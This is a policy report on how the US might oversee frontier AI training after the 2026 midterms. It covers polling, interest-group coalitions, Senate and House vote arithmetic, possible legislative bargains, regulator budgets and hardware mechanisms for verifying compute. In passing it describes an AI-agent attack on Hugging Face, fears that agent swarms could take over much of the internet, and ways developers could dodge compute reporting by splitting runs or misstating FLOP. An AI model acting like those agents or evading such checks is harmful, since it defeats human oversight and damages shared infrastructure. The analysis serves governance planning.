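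In an August survey of 1,000 adults by the article's authors, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. When asked to explain why in their own words, people most often cited environmental damage (28%), followed by noise and other effects on daily life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%). These figures add up to about the 65% who were opposed, so if each opponent gave one main reason, only about one in five objected to AI itself.

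Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that voters really want a pause on AI. He founded Evitable, a group that campaigns for one, and thinks the way to stop AI is to target the chips. The CBS exit poll gives him some support, because people who thought AI would do more harm than good also tended to oppose data centres. But fights over local data centres could instead have made people think worse of AI. The written answers in the August survey are more direct evidence of people's reasons, and they favour the local explanation.

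A ban on data centres restricts compute in a crude way, since chips need a building with a power supply. But developers can build in another state, and the ban doesn't help officials find out what anyone is training. Companies could also address one of the main local objections, higher energy bills, by generating their own electricity, which wouldn't change how they develop models or limit the size of those models. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50. When the Rainey Center told voters about a White House pledge under which technology companies would generate their own electricity, 56% supported it and 14% opposed it.

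Even more people worry about jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of over 4,400 adults in August 2025, 71% feared that AI would put too many people permanently out of work, while 61% worried about its demand for electricity, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. The obvious remedies are retraining, income support and rules on layoffs. A reporting rule wouldn't save jobs, and a limit on training would save them only if it kept companies from building models that could replace more workers. Still, CBS found that worry about jobs was especially common among people who want the government to restrict AI, so some of them might support a limit on training for economic reasons.

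Concern about children leads mostly to rules for products. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom signed a law on "companion" chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Their operators must have a plan for users who mention suicide and must remind children that they are talking to a machine. The law applies regardless of how much compute went into the model.

The public worry that most directly supports oversight of training is that people will lose control of AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. Dnews' *Ο φόβος για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη σαρώνει τον πλανήτη* reports that more than half the people Public First surveyed in each of six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Someone who believes this has a reason to want officials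 involved before a model exists. But CBS found that even more Americans worry about people using AI to harm others, and security rules or criminal penalties might satisfy those Americans. A kill switch might satisfy many of those who fear losing control, even though it works only if someone notices the problem in time.

### When majorities get a law

Large majorities often fail to get what they want from Congress. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. It adopted about 30% of proposals with a narrow majority in favour and about 43% of those with 80% support. The many veto points in American lawmaking favour the status quo. At these rates, a pause with 68% support would have less than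 an even chance of becoming policy within four years, before accounting for the money and influence of the companies against it.

Gilens and Page are better known for the stronger claim that ordinary citizens have almost no influence after accounting for the preferences of the affluent and of organised interests. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reply that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of the questions in that study, which leaves few cases where their influence can be distinguished. This objection doesn't affect the finding that popular proposals usually fail.

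Gun control shows that broad public support may not produce a law, even after many deaths. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. A bill to require background checks on more gun sales had been before Congress since 2011, and around nine in ten Americans supported the idea. In April 2013 a compromise version won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. In a Pew poll a few days later, only 47% of people were angry or disappointed about the result, and 39% were relieved or very happy. Many supporters of background checks evidently didn't mind much when they lost, while opponents cared a great deal. Sandy Hook is an exception to the pattern in the technology cases, where disasters usually led to a binding rule if a draft was ready.

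Researchers who are more optimistic about the influence of public opinion reply that it matters much more when an issue is salient. Paul Burstein concluded this in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), a review of earlier studies. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Lax and Phillips compared opinion with law on 39 policies in the American states. The law matched majority opinion only about half the time, and salience was one of the strongest influences on whether it did.

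Data centres fit this finding. Brookings (2026) describes how Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania went from generally supporting them to restricting them after his Republican opponent called him too favourable to technology firms. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but during the campaign he said it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium. Both governors changed position within about a year, but voters could see data centres from their homes, and few people can see a training run.

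The harder companies fight a rule, the more public attention it probably needs to pass. California passed SB 53 without much public attention because its reporting requirements put little burden on the industry. To pass a licensing requirement or a limit on training, legislators would need to fear voters more than they feared the companies. A disaster could help create that pressure, since most people already agree that AI should slow down and would mainly have to care more about it. The public would also have to connect the disaster with how companies train models, and stay interested until the vote. After the Sandy Hook shooting, four months passed before the Senate voted on a gun control bill, which gave the bill's opponents time to organise.

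## The coalition for training oversight and its opponents

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, which should make bills on AI training more likely to reach a vote. They won about 56% of the national House vote in November to the Republicans' 42%, the biggest margin in 50 years, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). But voters were mainly angry about prices and the war with Iran, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), and the party's plans for its first 100 days centre on living costs and investigating the Trump administration. The President can also veto any bill, so Republican votes will be needed by supporters of training oversight, who disagree among themselves about how much oversight they want.

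### What each group wants

The third column gives the highest level of oversight each group seems willing to accept. The last column is mostly inference, because groups rarely announce what they would give up.

| Group | Main aim | Highest level | What it might trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leadership | Slower progress at every frontier company | 3, but no pause | Strict rules for itself if rivals get them too |
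| OpenAI | One set of national rules | 2, with emergency orders | Compulsory audits for relief from state laws |
| Safety and consumer groups | Binding government standards | At least 2, often 3 | Uniform paperwork across states |
| Freeze campaigners | A halt to frontier development | 4, or a domestic halt | An end date for the halt |
| Unions | Jobs and state protections | Unclear | Support in return for help for displaced workers |
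| Data-centre opponents | Fewer data centres, lower bills | Unclear | Acceptance of sites that pay for their own power |
| China hawks | Keeping chips and models from China | 3 for exports, perhaps more for security | Security duties for American firms |
| State legislators behind AI laws | Freedom to go further than Congress | 2, some 3 | A common reporting form |
| White House | Fast development, one national standard | Voluntary 2 | Some federal rules for an end to state ones |
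| Chipmakers | Sales at home and abroad | 1 | Location checks for permission to export |
| Open-weight advocates | Freedom to publish models | Perhaps 1 | Reporting for the largest models only |
| Industry-funded committees | Light national rules | 1 | National reporting rules for pre-emption |

### The companies

Anthropic has moved furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them, but that an extra year or two now would allow much useful safety work. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He thinks a more capable swarm of agents could, within six to twelve months, take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

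In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposes stopping AI development because he thinks authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Hot Air, he would also rather have officials block particular models than cap compute. Thus even Anthropic, the frontier company that most wants training slowed, would use compute mainly to decide which developers the rules cover.

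A law would help a company that wants to slow down. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A law would remove that problem and stop a less cautious company from overtaking the others.

Bullock doubts that Anthropic means what Amodei's essays say. According to Common Dreams, he points out that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was the October draft, which was much weaker than what the essays propose, and he predicts that the company will keep opposing strong bills in practice. He suggests writing the bill that the second essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it, which would be a fair and easy test.

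OpenAI's priority has been a single set of national rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the framework OpenAI published in June described pre-emption in far more detail than the methods for measuring models, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become. Such limits would go well beyond audits, but to enforce them officials would need an agreed measure of intelligence and would have to apply it before training finished.

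The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* calls for governments to help develop, internationally, the technical and legal tools that a slowdown would need, but it doesn't call for a slowdown itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules, which the United States can adopt without waiting for China, may be better.

### Campaigners and partial allies

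In September consumer, safety and family groups wrote to Senate leaders through Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They said a federal law must, at a minimum, have the government set binding safety standards, make independent audits compulsory and leave states free to do more. The signatories include Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, so the coalition extends beyond people who worry about extinction. Some businesses outside the AI industry are also sympathetic. Lau and colleagues write that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants compulsory incident reporting and a government power to halt catastrophically risky models.

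Other campaigners go further and want to halt all frontier AI development. In early December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign for a halt, costing at least $1 million. Its director told AP that a halt would give Congress time to write a good law. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Rothman (2026) ridicules this choice in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalling a critic who thought the freeze strategically empty. The freeze movement asked for a mutual, verified halt by the United States and the Soviet Union. The House passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. A halt by the United States alone would be easier to explain but probably even harder to get through Congress.

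Safety advocates disagree about whether a company or country should stop training if its rivals do not. The essayist Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling companies and countries to stop regardless of what their rivals do. He fears that this would weaken the more careful developers, whom everyone would depend on if the global pause never came. The blogger thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that people who believe they are building something that might kill everyone should simply stop. He adds that the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. The difference would still matter in Congress if a bill restricted only American training.

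The allies with the most voters have other priorities. Unions and consumer advocates opposed the June House draft and its freeze on state laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). There is little evidence that unions would put the same effort into supporting a training licence. Data-centre opponents could also lose interest, because a law protecting electricity customers could satisfy many of them. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that includes such protections, Crowell & Moring report. A few politicians combine opposition to data centres with concern about AI itself, such as William Lawrence, an incoming Michigan representative who campaigned against local data centres and also wants a pause on AI.

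China hawks help the coalition, perhaps without intending to. They want tighter chip controls, which would also let officials know where chips are. They also want to stop China from stealing American models, and Wiblin suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. That would amount to requiring permission to train (level 3), with security as the only condition, and a senator could vote for it without believing that AI might escape human control.

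### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle coined the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people with moral reasons for a rule and people who profit from it. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close for a day. The two groups never needed to meet. Politicians could defend the law with the Baptists' arguments while the bootleggers quietly backed it.

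Yandle's theory also suggests that such laws go wrong in the details. The moral supporters care most about having a law and tend to stop watching once it passes, while the commercial supporters care about the details, which affect their profits. In AI, the safety groups are the obvious Baptists, and the possible bootleggers include the large developers and the firms that would sell audits. The opponents include both kinds too. Many advocates of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sincerely believe that nobody should control such an important technology, while Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells chips to people who run these models.

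A rule can be good even if its backers have a commercial motive. DuPont backed limits on CFCs partly because it had substitutes to sell, and the limits protected the ozone layer. But a commercial motive is a reason to read the rule's definitions and exemptions closely.

### Whether large firms want licensing to keep rivals out

Hot Air accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back competitors and put its own associates in charge of auditing them. The article relies heavily on insinuation about personal relationships, but it also repeats the claim that Anthropic's sample bill defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, when the largest current runs use about 10^27. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100 running at half its peak speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^27 about $1.4 billion. Many start-ups could raise $14 million, so requiring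 a licence at that level could keep some of them out of the market.

However, Anthropic's June framework, on which the bill draws, covers only developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. If the bill keeps that condition, the low threshold would mainly affect large companies' smaller models. Anthropic would be unlikely to propose exempting newcomers if it wanted to keep them out.

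The industry's record also counts against the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which would also have burdened newcomers that trained large enough models. Most of the industry's political spending has supported lighter rules. A waiting period before a company could use its best model for research would hurt the leading company most, though a company that had fallen behind might want the rule for that reason.

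The charge is more convincing when applied to auditors. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the October draft would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who hopes for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval. This would also be regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, but it would make the rules too weak, the opposite of what Hot Air fears. Congress could reduce the problem by having the government choose the auditors and charge the companies for them.

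Open-weight models are the clearest case where safety concerns and commercial interests favor the same policy. A developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so it would struggle to obey an order to halt one. A licensing system would probably treat such releases more strictly. That would benefit companies that sell access to closed models, because they compete with Chinese open-weight models that can cost a thirtieth as much to run, according to Hot Air's figures.

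### The White House, the chipmakers and the money

Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) reports that he withdrew a more ambitious draft before issuing his June order on voluntary model reviews, which explicitly rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing. But Koonin notes that senior economic advisers have argued for releasing frontier models only after developers show that the models are safe. Some people inside the administration might therefore help negotiate a bill.

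Nvidia has little to fear from a rule that makes developers report their training runs, but a limit on training would reduce demand for its most profitable chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Amodei and Jensen Huang had been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. One proposal for level 4 would still leave chipmakers something to sell, much as the CFC makers had. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that in October more than two dozen researchers suggested a pause of about ten years in which factories would make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing models well but can't practically train new ones. Nvidia would lose much of its advantage from selling chips that do both jobs, and rivals might catch up.

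The best-organised opposition comes from super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, favours light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million on the midterm elections. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei helped fund, spent over $63 million on candidates who want stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17.

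These totals are a poor measure of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. The side supported by AI and cryptocurrency committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. But much of the committees' money came from the crypto industry, and a Democratic wave would have beaten most of the Republicans they supported anyway. Both AI networks also largely stayed out of most general elections, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

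Money probably matters more in primaries, where fewer people vote. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and he lost his primary for Congress in June even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. Legislators will remember his loss, but they will also have noticed that Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, both won seats. In September Brockman withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give to Leading the Future, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

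### The case for regulating uses

Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the Energy Department, makes the most careful case against controlling the development of AI. He does not object to rules on how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, which governments can enforce within their own borders. But he argues that trying to restrict which systems people can build faces three obstacles.

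The first problem is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for the large factories and rare materials needed to make nuclear weapons, but anyone can copy a finished AI model in seconds, and from outside a data centre a training run looks the same as weather forecasting. The second is that countries tend to abandon agreements when compliance becomes burdensome, and AI brings military power as well as wealth. An agreement would therefore bind open societies while closed ones could cheat. The third is that slowing AI means giving up better diagnoses, medicines and harvests. Doctors, farmers and software developers would all have reason to object, so Koonin doubts that any government could maintain a limit for long.

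He would still require developers to keep records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open the records to a government body that could demand changes. These requirements amount to level 1 and part of level 2. He rejects approval before release because it implies that the government can stop a technology that others will build anyway.

Koonin is right that national rules can't control the whole world and that much of the American backlash concerns data centres and jobs. His account of verification is less convincing for frontier models. He writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough, and gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters. Trained on 15 trillion tokens, that model would need about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest current runs. A frontier run is far harder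 to hide, so inspectors would know where to ask, though they would still have trouble working out what the chips were doing.

Rules that covered only uses would also miss the kind of event that changed the debate in 2026, because no customer was using the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Koonin's record-keeping duty would have helped officials learn about the attack, which is a good reason to treat him as a possible supporter of reporting and supervision rather than an opponent of all oversight.

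### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal AI law could set a floor, letting states pass stricter rules, or a ceiling, making the federal rules the only ones. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, this choice is a key dispute between the political committees on AI. The White House and Leading the Future want a national standard. Most Democrats, the groups that signed the ARI letter and the legislators who wrote state laws want a floor.

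Anthropic has taken several positions on state authority in a few months. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Its October draft would have overridden some state rules, which was consistent with the June position only if the company thought the draft was strong. In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor" and shouldn't weaken companies' existing liability for harm, as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

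Technology groups complain about the cost of following different rules in each state. For reporting, that cost seems small for companies this large, since an incident report written to meet New York's 72-hour deadline could also meet California's 15-day one. Their objection is stronger for limits on training, because several leading developers are based in California and a cap adopted there could slow the industry nationally, even though voters elsewhere had no say in it.

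The election also made pre-emption more valuable to the companies. Democrats won full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues, and each new state law gives developers another reason to accept a federal law that replaces it. Democrats in Congress may therefore get better terms by waiting, but only if the states pass laws in the meantime.

### Counting votes in January

The House figures include a Minnesota recount that finished on 3 December and gave Democrats their 260th seat, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. They are also based on Republicans winning the two Louisiana runoffs on 12 December, as forecasters expect. Before the recount, Democrats had 259 seats and would have needed 31 Republicans to override a veto.

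| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed | What the number assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None | No more than 42 of 260 Democrats defect |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 of 44 | All 56 Democrats vote yes |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 | All 56 Democrats vote yes and all 100 senators vote |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 of 175 | All 260 Democrats vote yes and all 435 members vote |

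A filibuster lets a minority of senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. The 56 Democrats include independents who vote with the party, such as Bernie Sanders. For every Democrat who defects, the bill's supporters would need another Republican. Democrats close to the industry might reject a licensing requirement, while those who want to ban superintelligence might reject a weak bill that overrides state laws.

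Absences can make it easier to override a veto, but not to end a filibuster. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, while overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting. If five Republicans stayed away, 95 senators would vote and 64 would be enough, so supporters would need eight Republicans instead of eleven. A senator who didn't want to defy Trump openly could still help by missing the override vote.

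Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, and he names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republicans who have pushed for action. But senators who support some AI law may not support a training licence. Hawley's bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, for example, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Overriding a veto would take the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans. Wiblin expects this to be very hard unless public concern rises or the bill becomes too weak to be useful.

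### Committees and the President's signature

Every bill that hasn't passed by 3 January expires, so sponsors will have to introduce theirs again. The new bills then go to committees, whose chairs can decline to act. A reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project lists the committees that could claim jurisdiction over frontier AI. In the House they are Energy and Commerce, Science, Judiciary and probably Armed Services, and in the Senate they are Commerce and Judiciary. A bill that also covered chip exports would also involve House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking.

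A special committee on AI could bring this work together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, had not ruled one out as of October, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee but lost the Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. A reporting requirement could fall within one committee's jurisdiction. A licensing system with its own regulator, budget and security rules would probably involve several committees, so opponents would have more chances to block it.

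Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though on 20 November he suggested that he might work with Democrats on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Supporters could attach AI provisions to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, so that he could block them only by vetoing the whole bill. He did veto the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him nine days later, with many Republicans voting against him.

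### Three bargains that might pass

The easiest bargain would probably be a federal law that requires national reporting and audits and pre-empts only the state rules that duplicate them. Developers above a compute threshold would report large training runs and incidents, and auditors chosen by the government would check their compliance with federal standards. States would stop requiring their own reporting forms and duplicate audits, but would keep their power to license models, limit training and hold companies liable. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University has advised Democrats to look for overlap with the White House's priorities, so the bill might also include protections for children and electricity customers.

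This would reach levels 1 and 2. Companies would lose the right to refuse an audit, and Trump would have to accept compulsory rules he has so far avoided. Illinois would lose its own audit requirement before it took effect, and the groups behind the ARI letter would have to soften their demand that states remain free to do more. thezvi would prefer to offer pre-emption on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier models. That would protect training oversight but harm the interests of the family groups in the same coalition, which might then leave.

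China hawks and safety groups could instead agree on security. Congress would forbid a developer to train a model above a high compute threshold until inspectors had confirmed that the developer could protect the finished model from theft. In return, the hawks would get stricter chip controls and more money to catch smugglers. Sponsors could put the deal in the next defence bill, which would make it harder to veto but might delay it until late 2027. Companies would face delays and need more security staff, and Nvidia would lose sales. Safety groups would get a narrow form of level 3 that checked only whether a model was well guarded, not whether it was safe. The hawks would have to accept that an American training run might wait while a Chinese one went ahead.

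A third bargain would create a power now and delay its use. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes setting thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous, and encouraging companies to move resources elsewhere only if they cross one. Congress could build on this by letting the Commerce Department block training once a published test showed that a threshold had been crossed. People who doubt that AI will become so dangerous would give up little by agreeing, since they would expect the power never to be used. Safety groups would have a law ready if the danger became obvious, but they would have to fight over the thresholds now, and a badly chosen threshold might never trigger the power.

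Democrats might find this last bargain the hardest to accept, because the power would belong until January 2029 to Trump's Commerce Department, which published no standard for its June order against Anthropic. Congress could let officials act immediately but require a judge to confirm any order within days. That would give developers some protection from a political grudge without making the government wait for a court while a dangerous run continued.

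## Whether regulators could run such a regime

All three bargains would need officials who can check how much compute a developer used, judge whether its model is safe enough and defend that judgement in court. Few governments have such officials, and those that do often have not given them the legal power to act.

A hypothetical training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed the European, Californian and New York thresholds. On 100,000 H100s at half their peak speed, it would take about 70 days and use 168 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, renting the chips would cost about $420 million. CAISI, the American body most likely to test the finished model, gets about $10 million a year.

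### The agencies and their budgets

CAISI's budget is small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, while the think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed at a hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration has since asked for $27 million for 2027, and for 34 new AI posts in the programme that includes CAISI, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The June House draft would have provided $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, Axios reported.

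CAISI also lacks stable leadership. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to an AP story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. The centre stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration planned to have three senior officials report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

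Some people told AP that moving the centre closer to the President might bring it money and influence. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Such interference would be a minor problem for a centre that only gives advice, but it could ruin a licensing system, because developers and courts would have no reason to trust its decisions.

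The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs the chip export controls. It has several hundred staff and roughly $200 million a year, but it must also control goods from machine tools to aircraft parts, and its staff are better at tracing goods and buyers than at testing models. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on the most advanced models. By AP's comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, which would be around $80 million a year. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Britain probably has the best-funded testers of the three, but no law requires developers to let them test their models.

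### One training run from notice to penalty

The table shows who could act at each step today.

| Step | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the run | No federal duty; BIS could repeat its 2024 survey | Developer must notify the AI Office | Only if the developer chooses |
| Check of the compute estimate | Nobody | AI Office can demand information | Nobody |
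| Test plan | CAISI, by agreement | Developer must test; AI Office can question the plan | AI Security Institute, by agreement |
| Inspection | CAISI, if the company provides the model | AI Office can evaluate the model | AI Security Institute, if the company provides the model |
| Decision | BIS, through export licences | Commission can order a recall | Nobody |
| Appeal | Very limited for export decisions | EU courts | Nothing to appeal |
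| Penalty | State fines, and penalties under export law | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

Requiring notice of training runs is the easiest step to add where it is missing, since BIS has already run a compulsory survey and drafted a rule for regular reports. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but the state does not require notice of a training run.

Checking compute is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the American, European and British arrangements have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Officials can still catch a crude lie with arithmetic. Suppose the developer in the example reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the 10^26 threshold, but its cloud company billed it for 168 million chip-hours. The chips would then have run at only 15% of their peak speed, compared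 with the 50% the Commission assumes. An official could ask the developer to explain the gap, which might have an innocent cause such as long breakdowns.

Next, the developer and the testers have to agree on what to test. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods would check only whether it had made the right booking, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. Testers need the full record of what the agent did, but reading it takes much longer, and the company may not want to hand it over.

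Inspectors can learn a good deal from the model itself, but not whether the developer is secretly training another one. To find out, they might need to enter the data centre and see its records. The powers listed in the Commission's guidelines cover information and models, but not entry to a data centre. American and British testers depend on what the company gives them.

None of the three jurisdictions has a regular procedure for deciding whether a training run may start. The Commission can act against a model on the market, and BIS showed in June that it could use export law to halt access to one. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models together with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But a duty of care is a very general standard, so a developer would still have to guess how bad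 a test result must be for officials to block its model.

Appeals would have to be fast, because the chips in the example cost $6 million a day whether or not they are training anything. A European developer can challenge a Commission decision in court and ask the judges to suspend it, but a final ruling often takes years. American export law exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, which is one reason that law is a poor basis for a permanent licensing system.

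The fines in existing laws vary widely. California's maximum of $1 million would rent the chips for four hours. For a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum is $1.5 billion, which would matter to almost any developer. The June House draft also included civil penalties and whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026).

### What paperwork and cloud records can do

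Reporting (level 1) needs only paperwork and cloud records. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw, because they need this information for billing and fraud detection. A regulator could require them to identify customers who use a lot of compute and to flag an account once its chip-hours reach, say, half the reporting threshold. The companies could do this without looking at the customer's code or data.

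Software can also help to tell AI training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites classifiers that used signals such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the customers involved were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who were.

These records have a large gap when a company owns its data centre, because there is no outside landlord to report it. Officials would have to rely on the company's own logs, perhaps checked against its electricity supply. The 100,000 H100s in the example would draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which a developer could hardly hide from the power company, but the electricity meter can't show what the chips are computing.

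A customer can also divide a run among several cloud companies. If four companies split the example run equally, each would handle 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold. This would be difficult for a frontier run today, but the technique is improving, and start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. To catch such a run, cloud companies would have to share records with the regulator or one another.

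Outside testing (level 2) needs skilled people and access to models as well as records, but no new chips. Permission to train (level 3) could also work without new hardware when the developer rents its compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system where the developer notifies its government before a large run and the cloud company checks the notice before providing the chips. The board thinks this is technically feasible and could grow into a licensing system. A weakness is that several of the largest cloud companies train frontier models themselves or have invested in companies that do, so they might be reluctant to report a run that makes them money.

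Of the four levels, only a verified limit (level 4) seems to need new hardware, because its parties would not trust each other's paperwork.

### Twenty hardware mechanisms and how ready they are

*Hardware-Level Governance* (April 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring compute, verifying claims about it and enforcing rules, and rates each on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms get more than one rating because they have a simple version and a more demanding one.

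| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registers, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Metering on the chip, proof of training, hardware off-switches |
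| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Training that starts only after several parties approve it cryptographically |

The mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. One of these is on-chip metering, which would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters that do something similar, but they are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's basic software might be able to tamper with them.

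Proof of training would let an inspector check how a developer made a model. During training, software would regularly save a copy of the parameters and record which data the model was trained on next. The inspector would pick a few intervals, repeat the training for each and see whether it produced the next saved copy. Researchers have demonstrated the basic idea but do not yet have a version that is both secure and efficient enough for frontier models.

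A hardware off-switch would stop a chip unless an authority kept renewing its licence. In one design, up to 10,000 small circuits across the chip would each hold an allowance that shrinks with use. Each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. According to *Hardware-Level Governance*, 40,000 would probably not be enough once designers added protection against physical attacks.

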